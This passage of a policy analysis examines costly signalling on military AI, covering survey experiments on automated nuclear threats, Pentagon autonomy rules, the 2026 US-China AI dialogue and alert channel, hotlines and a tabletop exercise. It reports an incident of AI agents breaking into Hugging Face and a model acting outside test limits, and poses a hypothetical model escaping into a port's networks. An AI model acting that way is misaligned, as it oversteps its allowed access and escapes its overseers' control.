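Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments on automated threats and registered their hypotheses in advance. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 British Members of Parliament in October 2024.

All participants first read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin warns NATO not to attack the Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, and adds that Russia's radar and satellites could detect such an attack. This threat is ambiguous because it doesn't mention using nuclear weapons. Participants then read an explicit threat, in which Putin says Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of an attack. The explicit threat had two versions, one in which Russian AI systems would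 launch the weapon automatically and one in which people stayed in control. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order. Members of the public read one version, and MPs read both in random order.

In the 2023 survey, Schwartz and Horowitz told people outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence and its counterpart about Putin from the two later surveys to make the test harder.

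Explicit threats worked better than the ambiguous one. In the 2023 survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. MPs moved less. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the explicit threat under human control, and 39.1% after the automated one. On a 7-point scale of willingness to yield, they scored 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0 respectively. When that scale was reduced to a yes or no, support for crossing the line was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one.

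The evidence that automation itself makes a difference is less consistent. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems likelier | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| People are more willing to yield | Yes | Same direction, but not statistically significant | Yes, by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
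| An accident seems likelier | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

Schelling reasoned that automation makes people yield by persuading them that a launch is more likely. Only the 2023 survey found both effects, with 20% of people strongly opposed to crossing the line after the automated threat, compared with 10.9% after the human-controlled one. In the 2024 survey, people found the automated threat more credible but weren't clearly more willing to yield. MPs were more willing to yield but didn't clearly find the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

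The MPs' result is also not very firm. The 0.18-point difference has a p-value of about 0.04, apparently from a one-sided test for an increase, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The yes-or-no version is stronger, with about 9 percentage points less support for crossing the line (p ≈ 0.01). Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the MPs' answers on credibility that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited.

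The scenario also told participants that the automated system was on. A real government would have to find this out for itself, and the system's owner could switch it off or keep a hidden override. In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other throw the steering wheel onto the road, but a government has no comparable proof that its rival has handed control to software.

### The backlash

Explicit threats had drawbacks for the country that made them. Compared with the ambiguous threat, both kinds of explicit threat made the British public see Russia as more threatening, raised support for a significant increase in military spending, and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. Automation didn't clearly add to these effects, perhaps because people's answers were already near the end of the scale. Schwartz and Horowitz didn't ask the MPs these questions.

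Automation made the public more afraid that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake. A government that shares this fear may decide not to automate. But in brinkmanship the target's fear of an accident is part of what makes the threat work, so a reckless leader might welcome it. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the benefits of such a threat may come at once, while the target's extra military spending takes years to have any effect. A leader thinking only about the current crisis may therefore ignore the backlash.

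They warn that their finding "does not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems", which could raise the risk of nuclear use and deepen mutual suspicion. They advise preparing for adversaries who might adopt the systems and suggest international agreements to limit AI in nuclear command.

### Pledges of human control over nuclear launch

A pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons ties a government's hands too, but leaves its leaders free to change their minds in a crisis. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to such a pledge in November 2024. Britain and France have also made policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear command, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

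In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI that built on the 2024 statement, as reported in The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). In November, Perry World House, which Horowitz directs, observed that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have still made no formal commitment to renounce one.

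That ease makes the pledge a weak signal. Leaders have their own reasons to keep control of their arsenals, so a hostile government would probably make the same pledge as a peaceful one. Breaking it would cause an outcry only if somebody found out, which is unlikely, and a later leader could drop it without saying anything.

The pledge protects better against the kind of coercion that Schwartz and Horowitz studied than against secret automation. An automated threat can coerce only a rival that knows about it, so a government that wanted to use one would have to break its pledge in public and face the outcry. A government that automated its retaliation in secret, just to be sure of striking back, might never face that outcry.

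Judging by the MPs, a country that gives up automated threats loses very little bargaining power. The pledge is therefore easy to accept but weak evidence of restraint.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an analyst's example in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon, which then operates autonomously. Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the armed forces use it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in case of "urgent military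 need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

It's hard to say what would count as breaking the directive. "Appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. A foreign government that accused the Pentagon of a breach could expect a dispute over what these terms mean.

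The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote. The Deputy Secretary alone approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which cancelled the 2012 one. Congress has since made it harder to change the directive quietly. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why it made it. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The 2026 defence act requires it to notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. It may put further details in a classified annex.

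These rules are more useful to Congress than to Beijing. The notices go to American legislators, who may not want to publish them, so a foreign government can't safely infer from silence that there have been no waivers.

The directive was still in force in July 2026, but the Pentagon was in a hurry. A January memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth included the phrase "speed wins". By December the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth had proposed it only two months before the memo. A department in a hurry gains more from a waiver, so the same political penalty restrains it less.

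#### Turning the directive into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would put the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law. The draft describes what human judgment requires in more detail than the directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system would also have to record how it selects targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses, and could not use AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

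The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the act on 8 December. If the final law contains these rules, the Pentagon can no longer relax them by itself, and a president who wants to remove the nuclear ban will have to ask Congress in public. Reversing the rules would then be slower and more visible than reversing the 2024 statement.

Somebody still has to check that the Pentagon obeys the law. The draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Compliance was hard to check under the previous year's act, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026 but didn't require it to report that it had done so. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of whether the committee existed.

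### The 2023 political declaration

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of countries have endorsed. It sets out good practice, such as testing and training, but has no legal force and no inspectors. The February version called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States had removed that passage by November.

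Other endorsers would criticize a government that ignored the declaration if they noticed, but much of the practice it calls for takes place inside armed forces, where they probably wouldn't see a lapse. A government can also stop following the declaration without withdrawing from it, so outsiders can learn very little from a 2023 endorsement about what a country's forces are doing in late 2026.

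### Leaving a way out

A government can keep some flexibility by building limits into a commitment from the start. Rivals will then trust the commitment less, though how much less depends on the details.

An expiry date suits a technology that is hard to forecast, but it also lets an aggressive state plan to wait it out. Rivals may start to prepare well before the date. When New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, nothing replaced it. Perry World House thinks people overstate how quickly AI agreements would go out of date, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. This is a reason to set terms of several years. A commitment that continues until the government gives a year's public notice would be more credible than one with a fixed end date, since rivals would at least get a warning. Monitoring should also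 last as long as the commitment. The Pentagon's annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons are due to stop after 2029, even if the directive remains in force.

Narrowing a promise makes it easier to keep and often clearer, but rivals will look at what it leaves out. The Senate committee's nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. A leader who relies on a machine's list of targets keeps formal control but may lose some real control. The House version of the act is broader. It would require guidelines for AI systems that recommend or influence decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

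A threshold can also exclude the systems that matter most. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but covers only those with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used solely for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that only a few people may have access to some of the most powerful systems.

Stated exceptions are useful when a government can foresee an emergency but not its date. In the example at the start of this section, the government would break its promise in an emergency and suffer the penalty of 40. With an exception for emergencies, it could act without breaking its word, but it could also invent an emergency on an ordinary day to gain 10. If rivals would expose a false claim half the time, the expected penalty is 20, which is more than the government would gain by lying. If they would expose it only one time in ten, the expected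 penalty is 4, and the promise no longer deters the government. Lying is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below one in four. An exception therefore does less damage to credibility if the government has to announce when it uses it, give a reason and say how long it will last. The Pentagon's waiver notices contain all of this, and publishing them would inform rivals too.

A review clause lets a government correct mistakes, but it also gives opponents of the commitment a regular chance to weaken it. The damage is smaller if the review can change the methods but not the aim. For example, a government might update its testing standards every two years but require a separate legislative vote to let a weapon operate without human supervision. Perry World House notes that many AI standards are already partly public because the technology comes from commercial companies. Governments could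 cite those standards in a commitment, and rivals could then see for themselves whether a review had tightened or loosened them.

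## Reaching rivals, allies and the public at home

When a government publishes a commitment so that a rival can check it, allies, voters and companies read it too. If the United States promised never to use AI-guided weapons first, the promise might reassure China, worry an ally that counts on American forces to strike early in its defence, and anger voters who think their government got nothing in return.

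One audience's reaction can make a promise more credible to another, so extra audiences sometimes help. In a made-up example, a rival's trust is worth 10 to a government. A private promise has no downside, so a hostile government would make it too. But if the government promises in public, a worried ally restricts its use of a military base. The restriction is a loss of 4 for a peaceful government and 12 for one planning an attack, which needs the base more. The peaceful government still gains 6 by promising in public, while the hostile one would lose 2 and so stays silent.

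A hostile government could get around this by telling the ally privately that it doesn't mean what it said. The ally would leave the base open, and the government would again lose nothing by making the public promise. The rival's analysts should therefore watch what the ally does. An ally that complains loudly but changes none of its plans may have received a private assurance. But honest governments also want to calm their allies before an announcement, and a rival that finds out about those talks may suspect a trick.

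### Promoting "democratic AI"

CSET studied the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", a case in which the choice of audience mattered a great deal. The government tied the design, development and use of AI to human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy. In doing so, it showed others which values the United States claimed to stand for and let them judge the country by those values.

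Partners who don't share these principles may take the message as criticism. For example, a government that lets American warships use its ports but monitors its opponents with facial recognition may expect Washington to cut off its suppliers soon. It may then start buying from sellers who don't ask how their products will be used. CSET also warns that the policy exposes the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

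A strained partnership resembles an installment cost, since the strain continues whether or not Washington lives up to its principles. The strain is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere government would have avoided it, and such a government could easily do so by telling the partner privately that sales will go on as before. Refusing to sell the facial recognition system would be better evidence, because the seller would lose the contract.

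The charge of hypocrisy is closer to a tied-hands cost, because a government mostly incurs it by breaking its own principles. But critics will also hold Washington responsible for organizations it doesn't fully control, such as a city police force or a technology company, and they could point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance. A rival will probably call the United States hypocritical whatever Washington does, but the charge does more damage when it comes from allies and voters who believed in the principles.

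A narrower promise would reduce both problems. If American agencies promised to disclose every use of facial recognition, critics could check whether they had done so, and no partner would have to change its policies. But audiences would learn less from this promise about American foreign policy, and communicating that policy was part of the purpose of promoting democratic AI.

### When signals combine

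Governments rarely send one signal at a time. CSET uses the term multivalent signalling for sending several, which can reinforce or contradict one another.

Suppose a rival thinks a government is equally likely to be benign or hostile. The government then funds a test centre, which a benign government is twice as likely to do as a hostile one. The rival should raise its estimate of the chance that the government is benign to two in three. A second signal of the same strength would raise it to four in five, but only if the two signals are independent. If a single decision produced both, the rival learns almost nothing new from the second.

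Now the government does something that a hostile government is three times as likely to do as a benign one. The rival's estimate that the government is benign falls from four in five to four in seven, or about 57%, which cancels most of the effect of the first two signals. The size of the drop depends on the rival's view of what a benign government would have done, and the two sides may disagree about that.

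### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

In their 2026 contacts, the United States and China sent many signals to many audiences. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they discussed an official AI dialogue but didn't set one up. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent announced the dialogue afterwards and said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had already taken place during the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

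Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at the White House that week. The two governments then described it in slightly different words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
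| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence." The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text kept the ordinary one. Each government could therefore present the deal to its own public using the term it preferred. The difference may never matter, but it would if an American official later decided that the channel covered only the most advanced systems while a Chinese official expected a warning about any AI system that had caused serious harm.

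China has long argued that the United Nations should lead on AI governance. A reporter asked whether a bilateral dialogue closer to the American model meant that this position had changed. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should still be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). His answer was probably also aimed at the many countries that a bilateral dialogue excludes.

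### What happened in November

Bessent set out American expectations in a speech on 10 November. He wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary hadn't listed those subjects, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

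Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that picks its own target during a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

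Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported a broader agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

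It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, the governments hadn't announced a date. A week later, after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for that month. The governments may count the leaders' hour-long conversation as the exchange. But that conversation also covered trade, farming and Iran, so it can't have achieved much if they meant officials to compare testing methods in detail. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

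### Friendly words and chip restrictions

Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he hadn't done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

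Chinese commentators had complained about mixed messages even before the new restrictions. China Daily's editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China. Bessent rejected that reasoning, saying that competition had nothing to do with an agreement that a person should be involved before any major military operation begins.

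Bessent and China Daily disagree about what a sincere American government would do. If, as Bessent implies, any American government would restrict chips, whether or not it wanted to avoid an accidental war, then China can learn nothing from the restrictions about American sincerity on safety. China Daily assumes that a government serious about cooperation would have held back. Restricting chips also costs American companies sales, while praising a dialogue costs almost nothing. A Chinese official who has learned to put more trust in costly signals will therefore give the restrictions more weight than the praise, even if the restrictions aren't evidence about sincerity on safety.

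Washington could have reduced the confusion by telling Beijing in advance what the restrictions were for and confirming that they wouldn't affect the alert channel. It would have had to time the notice carefully, because advance warning would also have let Chinese buyers stock up.

The American public also heard mixed messages. In September, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and rejected calls to slow down, while the administration was already reviewing new models before their release, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* points out. Voters who fear losing to China and voters who fear the technology could each find something to like, but foreign analysts had to work out which message would guide policy.

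### What the alert system would do

Bessent said the channel would let each government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. After the September meeting, he told CNBC that he wanted shared protocols for the main dangers, such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and investigators later found that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also acted outside the limits of a test.

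By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would require an alert, or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful, telling Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. He said named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help establish the facts early in a crisis.

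A government will often be reluctant to send an alert. Suppose that admitting an accident does it 6 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while staying silent does it 30 if the other side discovers the intrusion and mistakes it for an attack. Sending the alert is then the better choice only if the government thinks the chance of discovery is above one in five. The channel will therefore mainly carry news of incidents that the other side would probably have noticed anyway, and neither side can treat silence as proof that nothing has gone wrong.

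A government could also send a false alert, claiming that AI agents it deliberately sent into a rival's networks had escaped by accident. Words alone would be cheap talk, but a sender could make the alert a costly signal by including records that let the rival block the agents at once. An honest government would lose little by this, because it also wants to stop the agents, while an attacker would lose the operation.

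Keeping alerts private would also help, because a government will report more accidents if its voters and its companies' shareholders don't hear about every one. But voters and shareholders then can't punish it for failing to report an accident, so the other side has to discover and punish the failure itself.

### Which parts are cheap talk?

Most of what the two governments had agreed to by the end of November required little sacrifice from them, but several changes could make it harder to agree in bad faith.

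| Part of the arrangement | Cost so far | A change that would add a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of military AI | Almost none | Tied-hands: a joint text that names the decisions a person must make |
| Regular dialogue | Officials' time, which either side can stop spending | Installment: a funded programme of joint research with contracts for several years |
| Alert channel | The modest expense of setting it up and staffing it | Tied-hands: a duty to report listed incidents within a fixed time, and to include records |
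| Exchange of testing methods | None until it begins | Reducible: each side pays in advance for a shared test centre, and can use it only while it shares results |

The joint text is probably the easiest of these to achieve, and it would show which of Bessent's two descriptions is right. The test centre would be harder because each government would worry about what the other might learn there. A state could also drop out once it had learned enough, so its advance payment would have to be worth more than the knowledge it could take away.

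A sunk cost, such as an expensive communications centre, would be a weaker signal, because a government that expected to profit from deceit would be just as willing to pay it as an honest one.

Some parts of the arrangement can rely on cheap talk, which works when both sides want the same thing. Neither government gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack, so a duty officer who calls to say "that was a malfunction" can prevent a crisis, as long as the officer at the other end has no strong reason to suspect a lie. Costly signals matter most for promises that one side would gain by breaking.

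Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reaches a similar judgment. She points out that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification, and would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of AI power. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. These are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the danger of accidental escalation.

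In her account, both governments face the same trade-off. They compete fiercely over a technology that could transform intelligence, targeting and command, but both worry about its role in decisions on nuclear weapons. China also sees AI as a possible danger to Communist Party rule. This matters for signalling because Beijing may accept controls on AI for reasons unrelated to reassuring Washington.

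### Is mutual restraint rational?

A confidence-building measure leaves both countries free to race. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) make the bolder claim that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Whether this holds depends on how dangerous a race is, as a simple game with invented numbers can illustrate.

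Two states each choose to race or hold back. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 10 and the other loses 10. Racing may also cause a disaster, in which case each state loses 100. In a low-risk world, the chance of disaster is 5% if one state races and 10% if both do. In a high-risk world, the chances are 20% and 25%. The table shows one state's average result.

| | Low risk, rival holds back | Low risk, rival races | High risk, rival holds back | High risk, rival races |
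|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −15 | 0 | −30 |
| Race | +5 | −10 | −10 | −25 |

In the low-risk world, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −10, although both would prefer 0. Friendly signals can't help, because a state would race even if it were sure its rival was holding back. A penalty of more than 5 for racing would make holding back the better choice, whatever the rival did.

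In the high-risk world, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in three, and race if it thinks the chance is lower. Signals are useful here because a state that starts with a lower estimate may need only modest evidence to change its mind. Restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did only if a second racer added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster.

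Mutual restraint is therefore rational only if both governments believe that the danger of racing outweighs the value of a lead, and that a disaster would hurt them wherever it began. Each also needs a way to verify whether the other is holding back. Finally, no third country or independent company can be racing while the two states hold back.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. Trump's slogan about winning suggests that he values the lead very highly, and Lonergan quotes a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing "the commanding heights" of science and technology. Leaders may talk this way to please audiences at home while privately fearing a disaster. If so, their public statements about the danger would be stronger signals than they appear, because a leader who has told voters that winning is everything would lose political support by making them.

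### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the pledge sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

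A signatory would lose very little by breaking the pledge. If it released a model without outside testing, it could say that testing hadn't been appropriate, and nobody could show that it had broken its word. The promise to share alerts is somewhat firmer, since a company that hid a serious incident from the others would look bad if they found out, but that promise still needs a definition of "serious".

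When companies sign a pledge as a group, the other signatories may notice a lapse that voters would miss, and they have a reason to complain if they are bearing costs that one member avoids. But if outside testing delays a careful signatory's release by a month, it may lose customers to Google or Meta, and it will then be tempted to decide that testing isn't appropriate.

Outsiders also can't learn much from who signed. A company that already paid for outside testing could sign and spend almost nothing more, and a reckless one could sign and rely on the vague wording. A refusal is just as hard to interpret, since the Trump administration objects to international rules on AI in general. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a pledge that their own government did not, a foreign official has to guess whether American policy or American companies will have more influence on how the technology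 develops.

The signatories could strengthen the pledge without recruiting new members. They could specify which kinds of model must have outside testing, agree on who may do the testing, and publish a yearly list of the models that went untested, with the reasons. A signatory would then have to defend each exception to its own customers and voters.

### Hotlines and incident sharing

In 2023, OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) sets out the results, which include hotlines, incident sharing and tabletop exercises. Cold War precedents include inviting foreign observers to military exercises and agreeing on how rival navies should behave when they meet at sea. Such measures can start small, and governments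 can easily change them as the technology develops. Governments can also easily abandon them, so joining is a weak signal of intent.

A hotline helps one side find out who or what caused an event. AI makes this harder, because an observer may not know whether a person or a machine made a decision. Shoker and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner that the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computerised Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the crew relied on that reading even though the system later corrected itself. An Iranian officer who saw only the missile couldn't have known about the system's error or the crew's reliance on it.

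Fake audio and video create a further risk. In March 2022, a fabricated video appeared to show President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Governments that rely on a hotline therefore need a way to confirm who is calling, such as codes they have exchanged in person.

A hotline is useless if nobody answers. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Researchers have suggested that Chinese officers see measures like hotlines as a disadvantage because they make provocative American behaviour seem normal, or that the officers fear blame for passing on bad news. Better equipment would solve neither problem, but agreeing in advance that taking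 a call is not an admission of fault might ease the fear of blame.

Incident sharing is less urgent and can be more routine. Airlines report near misses so that others can avoid the same error. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. Regular reports of minor incidents would also give both sides practice with the channel before a serious incident occurs. Companies would have to take part because they usually learn of a problem first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed US-China system lacked private-sector involvement.

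### A tabletop exercise

An exercise of the kind CSET recommends could run for a day with four teams. Team A plays the government that sends the signal, Team B plays its rival, Team C plays its ally, and Team D plays the legislature and press of Team A's country.

Suppose countries A and B are in a dispute over an island. A company in A is testing an AI model, which escapes and enters the computers of a port in B. The company tells its government at 9:00, and B's engineers notice the intrusion at 10:00. At noon, A sends B an alert through the official channel, describing the intrusion as an accident and promising to stop the model. An hour later, A's commerce department publishes a chip restriction that it has been planning for months.

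Before sending the alert, Team A writes down what it wants each of the other teams to conclude and seals the note. The other teams then write their interpretations without talking to one another. They estimate the chance that the intrusion was an accident, say what Team A would have lost by sending a false alert, and choose their next step.

| Team | Chance of an accident | Main reason | Next step |
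|---|---|---|---|
| What A hoped B would think | 90% | A sent a warning | Work together to stop the model |
| B, the rival | 35% | The alert came two hours after B had noticed, and the chip restriction followed | Put cyber forces on alert |
| C, the ally | 80% | A has no reason to attack a port | Ask why A warned B first |
| A's legislature and press | 70% | The company has had accidents before | Demand a public hearing |

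The organisers then open the sealed answer and compare. The largest gap is between the 90% that A hoped for and B's 35%. B's reasons show that the alert failed partly because, once B had found the intrusion, a liar could have sent it just as easily. A's officials may also discover that nobody thought to tell the commerce department to wait or to call the ally.

In a second round, A sends the same alert at 9:30, before B has noticed anything. If B's estimate rises to 60%, timing probably matters. A third round could keep the original timing and add records that let B block the model. If the organisers changed both at once, they wouldn't know which had made the difference. They should also use new players for Team B each time, since the first group already knows it was an accident.

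A few dozen players can't provide reliable percentages, but they can reveal an unexpected misunderstanding. Running the exercise with allies first would be less risky. A rival's officials may hide how they would really react, or use the exercise to learn what A considers serious, so the scenario should avoid real systems and real thresholds. The rules should also allow Team B to leave the hotline unanswered, as the Chinese military did in 2023, so that Team A has to find another way to deliver its message.

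## Signals sent by AI companies

Governments and the public often depend on AI companies for information about what the newest models can do and how carefully the companies handle them. Like an honest state, a careful company that wants to be believed can send costly signals. But its costs differ from a state's, and a costly act may have a commercial motive.

### What a company has to lose

A company that delays a model loses sales from the first day and may never win back customers who get used to a competitor's product, whereas a state that limits its own AI programme mainly risks falling behind a rival. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* describes the resulting dilemma, in which a company can send a low-cost signal without changing its behaviour much, but a costly one may prevent it from competing successfully.

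Companies also depend on researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, so a reputation for caution can help a company recruit. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined OpenAI's competitor Anthropic the same month (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

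Employees can send costly signals too. Under OpenAI's exit agreement, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he had given up his shares to remain free to speak. Someone with only a minor grievance would probably have kept the shares. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares.

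Promises can create legal costs years after a company makes them. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, seeking to prove that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and the company had to defend itself in court over a founding statement that had cost nothing to write. Daily Journal reported that in 2026 jurors heard a former director describe how little the board had known about the company's plans.

### When caution is good for business

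In a hypothetical example, holding back a model would cost a company 40 in lost sales. A careful company values the extra safety at 20, while a careless one doesn't value it at all. Holding back would also give either company a reputation for caution, which attracts customers, investors and staff. Whether each company holds back depends on how much that reputation is worth.

| Value of the reputation | Careful company's gain from holding back | Careless company's gain from holding back | Outcome |
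|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −30 | Both release: pooling |
| 25 | +5 | −15 | Only the careful company holds back: separating |
| 45 | +25 | +5 | Both hold back: pooling |

In the last row, the public is safer because neither company releases the model, but the public can't tell how either would behave if caution were no longer profitable. In the middle row, the careful company profits from its restraint, and the restraint is still informative. To prove that a company's caution was fake, a critic therefore has to show that a careless company would also have found it worthwhile, not just that the company profited from it.

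Judging how costly a signal is for a company requires knowing how the company makes money. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that firms' commercial incentives will affect national security interests such as limiting misuse and keeping AI systems controllable. A company that sells to banks, for instance, may earn more from a reputation for reliability than a company that sells entertainment would.

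### The delayed release of Claude

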